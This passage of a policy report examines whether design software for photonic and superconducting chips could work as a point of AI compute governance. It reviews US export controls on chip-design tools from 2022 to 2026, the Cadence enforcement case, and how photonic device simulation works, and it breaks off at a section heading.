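# Design software for photonic and superconducting circuits as a governance control point

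## Chip-design software and what makes it a point of control

Electronic design automation (EDA) is the software that engineers use to design, simulate and check chips before a factory makes them. A modern processor contains billions of transistors, too many for anyone to place by hand, and nobody can open up a finished chip to correct it. Making a corrected version takes months and costs millions of dollars, according to Harvard Edge's *From Code to Silicon* (2024), a university course text.

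The industry that sells this software is small. Kleinhans (2022), in *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*, put its 2021 revenue at $13 billion, including the ready-made circuit blocks that EDA firms license out. Contract chip factories and makers of chip-manufacturing equipment each took in more than $100 billion that year. Three firms collect over three quarters of the world's EDA revenue: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned American business.

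The EDA industry looks like a convenient place to apply pressure because it is small, has few sellers, and has so much depending on it. The United States restricted EDA exports to China in 2022 and again, for a few weeks, in 2025. Those restrictions concerned ordinary electronic chips. Photonic chips, which work with light, and superconducting logic chips, which work near absolute zero, need their own design software, and it is much less clear whether a government would gain anything by restricting it.

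### From idea to factory

A chip starts as a specification of what it must do, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers turn the specification into code that describes which data moves where on each tick of the chip's clock, and they simulate the code until it works correctly. Synthesis software translates the code into a network of logic gates. Physical-design software then places the gates and routes the wires between them. *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting the quality of a design from its code, notes that engineers often repeat placement and routing many times. Kleinhans counts more than 40 steps in the whole process.

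The software produces a layout, a file of shapes arranged in layers. The layout goes through physical verification before the customer sends it to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other people's designs. Verification has two main parts. A design-rule check compares the shapes with the foundry's limits on width, spacing and area. If a design breaks these rules, some of the finished devices may not work, according to *LLMs for Analog Circuit Design Continuum (ACDC)* (2025). The other check derives the circuit the shapes would form and compares it with the one the designer intended.

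The foundry supplies the design rules in a process design kit (PDK), which also contains ready-made components and measured models for one manufacturing process. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) lists libraries of standard logic cells, input and output circuits and memory blocks among the contents. Kleinhans writes that foundries also give their PDKs to EDA firms, which build them into their tools so that simulations match what a particular factory will produce. A designer therefore depends on both the EDA firm and the foundry, because even a good simulator cannot reliably predict how a manufactured chip will behave without the foundry's data.

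Photonic and superconducting chips go through much the same design process. According to *Accelerating Photonic Integrated Circuit Design* (2025), photonic designers still draw most of the light paths by hand, but the final rule check runs on verification tools from Cadence and Synopsys, the same firms that dominate ordinary EDA. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026) describes a design flow for quantum chips, which are related to superconducting logic chips. Its rule checker ran 76 geometric checks on a test chip of 28 components in 0.23 milliseconds. Checking a chip that small takes very little computation, and a reliable set of rules is probably harder to obtain.

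### Chips that use light, and chips that use superconductors

A photonic integrated circuit is a chip that guides, splits, modulates and detects light. Waveguides, which are narrow strips of transparent material, carry the light, and modulators write data onto it by changing its brightness or phase. For AI, these chips are attractive mainly as a way to move data between processors. Training a large model takes thousands of processors that constantly exchange results, and electrical wires waste more energy the faster and further they carry a signal. Optical links already connect machines in data centres, and chipmakers are moving them closer to the processors. A more speculative use is to compute with the light itself. As beams pass through a mesh of splitters, the mesh can carry out the multiplications and additions of matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the computation in neural networks.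 Limited precision and the overhead of converting between light and electricity have held this use back.

A superconducting logic chip does ordinary digital computing, but uses Josephson junctions instead of transistors. Each junction is a thin barrier between two superconductors. Many quantum computers also use these junctions, so the two technologies are sometimes confused. In the best-known family, single flux quantum (SFQ) logic, the presence or absence of a very short voltage pulse represents a bit. Each switching event uses far less energy than it would in a transistor, which matters because AI data centres are short of electricity. But the chip must be kept a few degrees above absolute zero, the refrigerator draws hundreds of watts for every watt of heat it removes, and dense memory that works at that temperature is scarce. So far these chips have mostly stayed in laboratories.

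### Steering AI through its hardware

Compute governance means steering the development and use of AI through the hardware it needs. The standard statement of the idea is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It argues that anyone can copy data and algorithms, while chips are physical objects, so large clusters of them are easy to detect, people can be denied access to them, and a regulator can count them. The supply chain is also very narrow. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips in 2020. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares this with nuclear technology, where each item on the main international control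 list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

Design software fits this argument awkwardly because people can copy it. Licence keys partly make up for that, though they are a weaker barrier than a locked warehouse. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, describes three customers in its *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* who went on downloading Cadence software after being added to a US restricted list, but never received the keys that unlock most of what they downloaded.

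Factory machines are much easier to control than design software, but controls on them may miss some kinds of chips, which is one reason to consider controlling the software too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) treats the concentration of the chip supply chain as an asset that governments should preserve, and lists ways of losing it. One is a new manufacturing method that produces AI chips without today's enormous factories. Barnett considers this speculative and unlikely soon, since new processes have historically taken decades to mature. Photonic and superconducting chips raise a milder version of the same concern. Their features are typically hundreds of nanometres across, so a foundry can make them without EUV machines, the most tightly controlled part of the supply chain. If either kind became important for AI, controls on EUV machines would not cover it, and a government would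 have to look for another point of control.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that US export controls on AI chips have worked reasonably well, but warns that each further control mechanism gives rival countries more reason to build their own computing ecosystem. This objection is stronger for hardware that is still young, because a rival has less catching up to do.

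### Denying, conditioning, observing

A control point is a place in a supply chain where a government can deny, condition or observe an activity by acting on a few suppliers. Most of the literature uses the word "chokepoint", which properly describes only denial. The founding text, *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), starts from the observation that global networks tend to develop hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from the network (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect").

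States do not always have both the power to collect information from a network and the power to shut others out of it. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States and its allies had the laws and agencies to do both in financial messaging. On the internet, the United States could require companies to hand over information but had no domestic institutions for shutting other countries out.

A middle option is to attach conditions. The supplier keeps selling as long as the buyer accepts certain terms, such as having no military customers or reporting regularly on what it designs. The terms can also be unrelated to chips. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the 2025 EDA restriction served as leverage, and Washington gave it up in a deal that included Chinese export licences for rare earths.

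Observation may be the hardest of the three to do well, as the Cadence order shows. From 2015 to 2020, the company's Chinese subsidiary sold or lent about $45 million worth of hardware, software and circuit designs to a customer that was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the US restricted list since February 2015. Staff in China had plenty of clues: the customer and the university shared personnel, equipment went to the university's campus, and the address on file did not exist but closely resembled a real one there. Cadence's American lawyers connected these facts only in September 2020. An EDA supplier can learn a great deal about who is designing what, but a government benefits only if someone at the supplier has a duty to look and a reason to report.

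Denial also tends to end observation. A customer who loses access moves to other tools, and the old supplier no longer sees the work.

### Why market share is a poor guide to leverage

Leverage is the delay, cost or loss of performance that a restriction imposes on its target after the target has adapted. The target's ability to adapt matters most. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, illustrated this in an interview for *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (Diggle and Bartholomew, 2025). If a country that made 90 percent of the world's clothing stopped selling T-shirts to the United States, Americans could start a T-shirt industry within months. Refined rare earths, where China's share is also around 90 percent, would take many years to replace.

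Where substitutes are imperfect, the last few points of market share give a supplier more power than the rest. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, trace the study of such power to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that trade can benefit both sides and still leave one dependent on the other. They argue that a country controlling 95 percent of an input can dictate terms, while at 85 percent the target has enough of an alternative to resist. Their main example is Russia, which built its own payment system after 2014 and so blunted the financial sanctions of 2022. The two percentages illustrate a model and are not measurements of any particular market. Kleinhans cites earlier estimates that the three big EDA firms held 90 percent of the Chinese market, and assumes 80 percent in one calculation of the market's size. On Clayton, Maggiori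 and Schreger's account, a few points make a large difference in that range.

In terms of how hard they are to replace, Kleinhans considers the most advanced EDA tools closer to rare earths than to T-shirts. EDA firms typically spend over 35 percent of revenue on research, which only large sales can support. Engineers also dislike relearning their tools, and foundries would rather adapt each new process to three suppliers than to thirty. Writing in 2022, Kleinhans thought it highly likely that Chinese alternatives would appear in the short to medium term for single design steps or particular types of chip, but did not expect any Chinese firm to cover the whole design process within the decade, let alone for the most advanced chips.

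That split suggests judging tools one at a time. Mertens argues in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* that one of a firm's products can be a potent chokepoint while customers can easily replace another. Large chip companies told the UK's competition authority that they pick the best EDA tool for each stage from different suppliers, according to the CMA's *Anticipated Acquisition by Synopsys of Ansys*. A customer used to mixing tools can replace a weak one fairly easily, unless no other supplier makes a comparable tool.

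### Five conditions

A restriction on design software gives a government lasting leverage over AI only if all of the following hold.

1. Necessity: designers need the tool, and cannot reach an acceptable chip by hand calculation or by trial and error in the factory.
2. Concentration: its suppliers are few, and they sit in jurisdictions that will cooperate.
3. Lack of substitutes: the alternatives are poor, or would take a long time to build.
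4. Enforceability: officials can write a rule that covers the tool, and can tell when someone breaks it.
5. Relevance: the hardware that the tool helps to design matters for AI computing.

The first three are close to Kleinhans's description of a perfect chokepoint, an indispensable product from very few companies in a market that is hard to enter. They also resemble what *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026), from the Tony Blair Institute, calls exposure. Sim, Smith and Kakkad add strategic importance, and then ask whether a government can feasibly change the situation. Their framework is mainly meant for countries subject to restrictions, so it gives less guidance on whether the country imposing a restriction can make it effective.

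For EDA that is a serious gap. Reinsch and Junusova, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, rate enforcement problems and a shortage of skilled workers as bigger threats to American economic security in chip design than Chinese efforts to do without American tools. (The EDA industry's trade association helped to pay for their study. It has an interest in scepticism about controls, though the Cadence case supports the point about enforcement.)

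Relevance can also decline while the other four conditions still hold. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can distil a large model into a cheaper one of comparable ability. Both trends weaken every form of compute governance, and they would weaken it most where the restricted hardware is only modestly more efficient.

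The five conditions are matters of degree, but strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. In a hypothetical case, two firms, one in California and one in the Netherlands, sell the only program that accurately simulates a certain optical component. Everyone who designs these components uses the program, and AI data centres buy millions of them. The program needs a new key each month to keep working. The two governments order the firms to stop issuing keys to designers in a third country. Design work there stops within weeks, and writing a replacement program takes four years.

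The case changes if a university in the third country already has a free simulator. It runs a fifth slower and almost no one uses it, but the local foundry has checked its results against real chips. After the ban, designers spend three months learning to use it and then carry on. The restriction delayed them by only three months, even though it was perfectly enforced and the two firms had 98 percent of the market before the ban. The firms have also lost those customers permanently.

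## What controls on mainstream chip-design software have achieved

The ban and the free simulator in that example are hypothetical, but the United States has imposed similar restrictions on mainstream chip-design (EDA) tools more than once since 2022. Those tools are probably the hardest design software to replace. If controls on them have provided little lasting leverage, there would have to be some special reason to expect controls on photonic or superconducting tools to do better.

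### Why a rival tool is hard to build

A processor with billions of transistors has far more possible arrangements of gates and wires than any computer could try. Placement and routing software uses shortcuts to find a good arrangement in hours or days, and the big suppliers have spent decades tuning those shortcuts on their customers' designs. Much of the underlying theory is public, but the tuning is not. A rival program with poorer tuning may leave the wires a little longer, which makes the chip run slower and hotter.

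A good program also needs a foundry's support. The foundry writes its design rules as a script for particular checking programs, of which Siemens' Calibre is the best known, and certifies the versions whose results it trusts. An advanced process has thousands of these rules, compared with the 76 checks in the quantum-chip flow of *From GDSII to Wafer*. A designer who relies on an uncertified checker risks months of work and millions of dollars. Chinese foundries have strong reason to certify Chinese tools, but TSMC and Samsung, which make the most advanced chips, have much less.

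EDA firms also have to keep updating their software, because a foundry revises the PDK repeatedly while it develops a new process. Old versions still work for the processes they were built for. A customer who loses access to new versions can therefore keep designing older kinds of chip, but will fall behind first on the newest ones.

### Restrictions from 2022 to 2026

In August 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors the gate, the electrode that switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel that carries the current. Earlier advanced transistors had the gate on only three sides of the channel and leaked more current. Samsung uses the new structure in its 3-nanometre chips, and TSMC and Intel chose it for their 2-nanometre generation, according to a machine-written summary attached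 to Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025).

Chinese foundries were not making chips of this kind in 2022, so the rule mainly affected Chinese firms that hoped to design them and have a foundry in Taiwan or South Korea make them. Most Chinese customers could still buy tools for older transistors. The rule's separate effect is hard to determine because in October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began a much larger series of controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which affected many of the same companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces those controls up to the present.

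The next restriction was far broader. Cadence and Siemens received letters from BIS dated 23 May 2025, and Synopsys received one on 29 May. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* explains that BIS uses these "is informed" letters to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, normally to particular customers. This time the letters covered a whole country. Cadence needed a licence to supply software and technology in two broad export classes whenever a party to the deal was in China, or was a Chinese military user anywhere in the world.

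BIS gave the industry little guidance on what it could still sell. A Commerce Department spokesperson said only that the department was "reviewing exports of strategic significance to China", according to TechRepublic's *Trump Administration Orders US Chip Design Software Firms to Stop Sales*. The companies complied quickly anyway. By 29 May, an employee of a Chinese design company could no longer download Cadence's software or Calibre, Caixin found, although Synopsys' tools were still available that day. Synopsys withdrew its quarterly and full-year financial forecasts, according to TechCrunch's *US imposes new rules to curb semiconductor design software sales to China*.

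The restriction was at least partly a bargaining move. China had been slow to approve rare earth exports, and the White House responded with several restrictions at once, including the one on EDA software. Barely two weeks after the letters went out, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that Washington might ease semiconductor controls that were "very important" to China, according to Hawkins (*Chip design software makers win US reprieve in China trade deal*). Talks in London in June did not immediately end the restriction, according to Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025). Under the agreement that followed, the United States would again allow exports of EDA software, ethane and jet engines once China sped up its approvals of critical mineral exports.

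BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. The next day, Siemens announced that its Chinese customers had full access again (Hemmelgarn, 2025, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn*), while Synopsys was still working to restore access (Synopsys, 2025). The restriction lasted 40 days for Cadence and Siemens, and 34 for Synopsys.

Three months later, on 10 October 2025, President Trump turned to software controls again. He threatened to restrict exports of "any and all critical software" from 1 November, along with an extra 100 percent tariff, in response to new Chinese export controls (Bloomberg's *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls* (2025)). A White House official later confirmed that the administration was considering a ban on a wide range of software. Reuters had compared the plan to the measures against Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, according to Bloomberg's *US Considers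 Broad Software Curbs on China, White House Says* (2025).

On 1 November, the day the controls were due to start, the US government instead announced a trade deal with China. No software rule seems to have followed. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's account of selected measures up to June 2026, mentions none.

In the deal, the United States also temporarily gave up an existing control. The Affiliates Rule, then about a month old, extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm in which they held at least half the shares. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 (International Trade Insights, 2025). Without the rule, an EDA firm can more easily sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company. Miller & Chevalier noted in August 2026 that the rule would return automatically in November unless trade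 talks or other developments changed the plan.

As of December 2026, most Chinese chip designers can still buy most American design software. They need a licence for gate-all-around tools, and companies on the Entity List, the main US list of restricted buyers, need one for everything. The newest chip rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers Chinese companies' use of AI chips in data centres abroad and exports of those chips to five more countries. It also applies to software related to the chips, but Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes does not include design tools.

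Under the part of the rule that concerns chip design, a foundry or packaging company must presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. It has fewer ways to show this when the designer comes from a country such as China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the aim is to oversee companies that use advanced factories in third countries. The foundry can therefore be an obstacle for a Chinese firm that wants a chip made in Taiwan, even if the firm has all the software it needs. The United States has recently focused on controlling where designs go for manufacture and has mostly left the design tools alone.

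### What happens when a supplier cuts a customer off

Customers usually rent EDA software for two or three years at a time. They install it on their own machines, and a licence key limits how many people can run it and for how long. The supplier cannot easily switch it off remotely. Kirkland & Ellis explain that the May 2025 controls did not affect software already installed in China, but suppliers had to stop providing updates, patches and other services.

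The harm from a cut-off of this kind builds gradually. Engineers can carry on as before at first, but some weeks later they may hit a bug that the supplier would normally fix. After several months the foundry may revise its process design kit (PDK), and the installed software may not handle the new version properly. The software's licence keys expire only after that, at different dates for different customers, and the supplier needs a government licence to issue new ones. A company halfway through a design for an established process might finish it without much trouble, but one about to start on a new process would be in difficulty much sooner.

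Support is a large part of the product for the most demanding customers. In a 2019 account review quoted by BIS, Cadence's Chinese sales team listed among its strategies strong support for one customer's 7-nanometre project and a deep understanding of that customer's technical requirements. Cadence engineers visited the site, set up equipment and dealt with faults. Users of pirated copies get none of this. A pirated copy can keep working after the licence would have expired, but it becomes outdated without updates, just as a legitimate copy does.

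Some of what EDA firms sell cannot be pirated. Large chip companies test unfinished designs on emulators, machines that imitate a chip fast enough to run real programs. They also license finished circuit blocks. According to BIS, software sold separately made up only $2.6 million of the $45.3 million in goods that Cadence unlawfully supplied to the Chinese military university. The rest was $22 million in hardware sales, $10.8 million in circuit designs, and $9.9 million in loaned hardware with some related software. These figures cover only one customer, but they suggest that a government worried about advanced designs should pay attention to the machines and circuit blocks as well as the programs.

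Obtaining the tools through a third party is probably a bigger weakness in the controls than copying. A listed company can use an unlisted affiliate, or pay a design house that still has a licence. The May 2025 letters closed most of these routes inside China because they applied to everyone there. As Kirkland & Ellis describe the wording, though, the letters seem not to have covered a civilian Chinese company's design office in another country if no party in China took part in the transaction.

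Suppliers may soon be able to cut customers off much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI and Synopsys announced GPT-Synopsys, an AI model that operates Synopsys' tools by itself and passes the results to an engineer for review. OpenAI will provide the servers, and customers will get the computing power, the model and the tool licences as one package. A supplier could end that service in an afternoon, and the customer could then run neither the model nor the tools.

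Synopsys may offer Chinese customers a different arrangement. It is exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to build similar tools for the Chinese market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国 AI 实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计*, an October 2026 Chinese news report citing Nikkei Asia. If the model belongs to a Chinese laboratory and runs in China, Washington could still cut off Synopsys' tools, but the laboratory would keep the model and whatever it had learned about using them.

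### The Cadence case

The best public evidence on enforcement comes from the Cadence case, which the company settled in July 2025, the same month BIS withdrew its letters. Cadence's customer was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List for using American parts to build the TianHe supercomputers, which BIS linked to work on nuclear explosives.

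In 2015 an employee of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary warned colleagues to be careful what they called the customer, because the subject was too sensitive. Some of the warning signs reached senior people. In 2016 the vice president for the Asia-Pacific region complained that Cadence was losing business by withholding hardware from the customer over a late payment, and described the customer as the chip designer for TianHe. Cadence then made more than $43 million in sales to the customer. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that colleagues could find no trace of the company online in English or Chinese. Cadence then exported another $15.6 million of goods to it.

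After BIS tightened its rule on military users, Cadence's American lawyers responded by introducing stricter checks, which finally exposed the customer's connection. Cadence stopped sales to the customer in September 2020.

Within weeks Cadence was arranging to transfer the customer's contracts to Phytium, a chip designer that one Cadence employee called "the same customer". The customer received software and circuit designs under this second name, with Cadence's help, between November 2020 and February 2021. Cadence dropped the planned hardware transfers and put Phytium on hold in March 2021, about a week before Phytium was itself added to the Entity List.

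Cadence admitted 61 violations. Three involved downloads by customers it had already cut off: the Russian chipmaker Mikron, the Chinese foundry SMIC and Huawei. BIS imposed a civil penalty of $95.3 million and ordered two internal audits, with reports due in March 2027 and March 2028. Cadence also pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case. It had to pay half of the civil penalty within 30 days. BIS suspended the other half until Cadence paid the criminal penalty, and would then credit that half towards the civil total. Miller & Chevalier puts the combined penalties and forfeitures at $140 million.

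Cadence's penalty was about three times the value of the shipments and roughly a quarter of its annual sales in China. Other suppliers will probably check their customers more carefully as a result. But the first unlawful export was in 2015 and the penalty came ten years later, long after the university had received its equipment. A control on design tools can therefore punish a careless supplier without having delayed the customer much.

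### Market shares and lost sales

Estimates of the three American and German firms' combined share of the Chinese market differ. MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025) puts it at more than 70 percent. TechSpot's *Trump blocks China from key semiconductor design software*, which draws on the Financial Times, puts it at about 80 percent. The summary attached to Caixin's report gives 80 to 90 percent of a market worth $3.75 billion in 2024.

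The last of these figures is hard to reconcile with the companies' own sales. Synopsys sold almost $1 billion in China in its 2024 financial year and Cadence $550 million, according to the news aggregator Briefly's *Trump bans sales of chip design software to China*. For the three companies to reach even 80 percent of $3.75 billion, Siemens, the smallest of them, would have had to sell about $1.5 billion of EDA in China, nearly as much as the other two combined. The $3.75 billion total may include circuit blocks or other products that the market shares leave out.

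This uncertainty matters for judging leverage because, according to Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, a few points of market share can determine whether a supplier can dictate terms. The published estimates for China run from just over 70 percent to 90 percent, which is too wide a range to show whether the three firms are above or below any such threshold. The estimates also don't show a trend, since the differences between sources are larger than any likely change over two or three years.

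The restriction cost the suppliers little. At their 2024 rate of sales, Synopsys and Cadence would have earned about $150 million in China during the weeks it lasted. Their actual loss was probably much smaller, since many customers had already signed contracts and others could postpone their June purchases until July. Investors were still relieved when the restriction ended, and both companies' shares rose by as much as 6 percent.

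The industry has done very well since then. Cadence (2026) reported revenue of $1.633 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 22 percent on the year before. SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue* (2026) reports that purchases in Asia outside Japan rose 17.7 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, to $2.26 billion. That regional total combines China with Taiwan and South Korea, where demand for AI chips is booming, so it could hide a decline in China. But the figures rule out serious damage to the industry as a whole from the episode.

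Chinese suppliers remain small, with less than 10 percent of their home market in 2024, according to the summary attached to Caixin's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025). That summary is another machine-written digest, and it gets at least one date wrong. If the share is right and the market was worth $3.75 billion, their combined domestic revenue was less than $375 million. If they put the industry's usual 35 percent of revenue into research, their domestic sales could fund about $130 million of research a year, while Synopsys alone could fund about $2 billion. State money and private investment can narrow the gap, but it is very large.

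### Pressure or substitution

Those who think the controls are effective can cite the 2025 deal in which Beijing agreed to speed up mineral exports in return for concessions that included access to EDA software. Trivium China thought a lasting ban would have been disproportionately disruptive because Chinese chip designers depend heavily on these tools. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former China adviser at the US State Department, told Hawkins that restricting EDA licences would have dealt "a decisive blow" to Huawei's plans for its next chips.

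The bargain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States also offered ethane and jet engines, and nobody outside the talks knows how much the software was worth to Beijing. The bargain also had drawbacks for the United States. Some American officials had wanted EDA controls for years as a security measure and objected to trading them away. The trade also let China negotiate over export controls, which Hawkins describes as a longtime Chinese goal.

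Fedasiuk also described EDA software as one of the few supplies to Huawei that controls had not restricted. That is difficult to reconcile with the Cadence case. The United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, and Cadence treated Huawei as a terminated customer and withheld the keys for most of the software it downloaded. Huawei may still have had older licences, or access through other companies, which a ban covering all of China would have closed off. But it had been partly cut off for about six years by the time of the letters.

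Huawei's experience is a longer test of the controls than anything that happened in 2025. By March 2023, Huawei and several Chinese software firms had developed their own design tools for chips of 14 nanometres and above, according to the summary attached to Caixin's report. Leading manufacturers had introduced the 14-nanometre generation almost ten years earlier. Huawei nevertheless kept designing its Ascend AI processors, which by May 2025 concerned BIS enough for it to warn companies about using them. Old American tools, partners' tools and Huawei's own tools could each explain part of this, but outsiders cannot tell how much. The cut-off must have delayed Huawei and cost it money, but it did not drive the company out of chip design.

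The interruption of 2025 was too short to answer the same question for the rest of China. A complete chip design often takes more than a year, and most licences last longer than that, so few customers can have lost the use of their tools. Hassett's remarks also gave them a reason to wait for a deal instead of switching. The interruption showed that suppliers can stop serving a country within days and resume almost as fast. But forty days was too short to show whether Chinese tools can take an advanced chip to manufacture, how quickly old versions lose their value, or how well BIS would have policed affiliates and foreign offices.

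The argument against restrictions is that each one gives Chinese customers a reason to stop depending on American suppliers. Hawkins reports that EDA companies worried in July 2025 that customers would look elsewhere even after sales resumed. The threat of October 2025 must have given them more reason to do so. Ethan Qi of Counterpoint Research told Caixin that he thought the technical barrier was lower for EDA than for other chipmaking tools, and emphasised cooperation between software firms and chip designers. A ban would encourage such cooperation, because designers who can still buy from Synopsys have little reason to spend time finding faults in a Chinese product.

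Chinese suppliers are expanding. Empyrean, a leading Chinese EDA company, has been buying and investing in other firms to fill gaps in verification, placement and routing, and logic optimisation, according to Li (2026), in *Empyrean's EDA acquisitions could give Korean chip designers cheaper tools*. It is unclear how much of this expansion the American restrictions caused, because China wanted its own design software before 2025, and Huawei's tools came two years before the letters. The threats probably sped up an existing policy.

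In November 2026, more than four years after the first restriction, Empyrean was still assembling central parts of the digital design process, which fits Kleinhans's prediction that no Chinese firm would cover the whole process within the decade. The tools China has found hardest to replace, for logic optimisation and for placement and routing, matter most for chips with millions or billions of gates. Photonic designers work largely by hand and have much less use for them, so China's difficulty in replacing them offers little protection to suppliers of photonic tools.

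## What photonic design software computes and which parts are hard to replace

Photonic chips typically have hundreds or thousands of components, and their designers need software mainly to predict how light will behave. A waveguide leaks light if it bends too tightly, whereas an electrical wire works in much the same way whatever path it takes across a chip. Light also travels through a waveguide at a slightly different speed if the waveguide is made a few nanometres too wide.

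Photonic chip designers first simulate single components, then simulate the circuit those components form, draw the layout, and check it against the foundry's rules. A designer who uses only ready-made components from a foundry's process design kit (PDK) can skip the first step because someone else has already simulated them.

### Simulating one component

Device simulation takes the shape of a component, the optical properties of its materials and a description of the light going in. It calculates what share of the light leaves through each port and the phase of that light, meaning the point the wave has reached in its cycle. The standard method is finite-difference time-domain (FDTD) simulation, which Kane Yee published in 1966.

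Light consists of electric and magnetic fields, and Maxwell's equations describe how a change in one produces the other. An FDTD program divides the component and its surroundings into small boxes, or cells, and stores three electric and three magnetic values for each. It works out every new electric value from the differences between nearby magnetic values, then does the reverse, and repeats both operations thousands of times while the light crosses the component. Lu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *A systolic update scheme to overcome memory bandwidth limitations*, give the rule for one of the electric values. Slightly simplified, it is:

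new Eₓ = old Eₓ + (Δt/Δy) × (change in H_z along y) − (Δt/Δz) × (change in H_y along z)

E is the electric field, H the magnetic field, Δt the time step, and Δy and Δz the dimensions of a cell. The other five rules have the same form. A capable student could write a basic solver from all six in a few days.

The time step has an upper limit because a value can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, and the calculation becomes unstable if real light would travel further than that in the same time. For cubic cells with sides of length Δx, the limit is Δt ≤ Δx/(c√3), where c is the speed of light. With 20-nanometre cells, the limit is about 0.0385 femtoseconds, so simulating one picosecond takes at least about 26,000 steps.

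A component that measures 20 × 10 × 3 micrometres with its surroundings fills 1,000 × 500 × 150 cells, or 75 million, on a 20-nanometre grid. Simulating one picosecond, long enough for light to cross the component about three times, takes about 26,000 steps and therefore about 2 trillion cell updates. Halving the grid spacing requires eight times as many cells and twice as many steps, so the work increases 16-fold.

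Liu and Poon (2025), in *Comparison of Lumerical FDTD and Tidy3D for three-dimensional FDTD simulations*, simulated six standard components with two commercial solvers, the widely used Lumerical FDTD and the newer, cloud-based Tidy3D. On the finest grid, the Lumerical simulation of a directional coupler, in which two waveguides run so close together that light crosses from one to the other, used 97 million cells and 21,303 steps, or about 2 trillion cell updates. The simulation took 81 minutes on a 24-core workstation and under three minutes on rented graphics processors (GPUs). A ring resonator, a loop in which light circulates many times, took 28 hours on the workstation and 24 minutes on the GPUs.

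An 81-minute run is tolerable for one simulation, but optimising a component may take hundreds of them. In inverse design, the engineer specifies what the component should do and the software adjusts its shape step by step. Each round takes two simulations, according to *Toward Intelligent Electronic-Photonic Design Automation for Large-Scale Photonic Integrated Circuits* (Zhou, Ma and Gu, 2025). A hundred rounds on the coupler would take 11 days on the workstation and about nine hours on the GPUs.

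Speed is therefore a large part of what a commercial solver offers, and achieving it takes skilled programming. A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it fetches numbers from memory, and FDTD does very little arithmetic per number fetched. Lu and colleagues estimate that a straightforward program would use only about 1 percent of a modern GPU's computing capacity. They rearranged the calculation to keep small blocks of cells in the GPU's fastest memory and reached 0.15 trillion updates per second on an Nvidia H100, about 5.5 times the speed of the straightforward version. At that rate the 2-trillion-update example would take 13 seconds, but a practical simulation would be slower because their test left out light sources and recorded no fields.

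Developers outside commercial firms can also write fast solvers that handle large simulations. *Accelerated inverse design of passive Si Photonics* (2025) reports that an open-source GPU solver ran up to 100 times faster than conventional code on CPUs. *A flexible framework for large-scale FDTD simulations* (2024) describes another free solver that handles grids of up to 2.3 billion cells.

The two commercial solvers mostly agreed once the grid was fine enough. For the coupler, their results on the finer grids differed by at most 4.6 percent. But both could be badly wrong on coarse grids. Lumerical calculated that a mode converter, which changes the pattern of light in a waveguide, would transfer 96.7 percent of the light on the coarsest grid but only about 50 percent on finer ones. Widening the range of wavelengths in the ring simulation shifted Lumerical's resonances by 3.5 nanometres,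 nearly half the distance between them, until Liu and Poon set the cell size by hand. An inexperienced user could easily have believed the wrong result.

Liu and Poon compared the programs with each other, not with manufactured chips. Still, a newer company had reproduced most of the established solver's results, which suggests that a well-funded competitor elsewhere could do the same.

Simpler methods are enough for many components. A mode solver uses a waveguide's cross-section to find its modes, the patterns of light that can travel along the waveguide without changing shape. A cross-section of the example component has 75,000 cells, a thousandth of the total, and the calculation has no time steps. For each mode, the solver gives an effective index, which is the speed of light in a vacuum divided by the speed of the mode's wave crests.

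Eigenmode expansion extends this to whole components. It cuts the component into slices, finds the modes of each slice and matches them where the slices meet. Lengthening a uniform slice adds almost no computation, so the method suits long, gradual tapers. Irregular shapes scatter light into so many modes that FDTD is usually the better choice.

### Why a circuit simulation depends on the foundry

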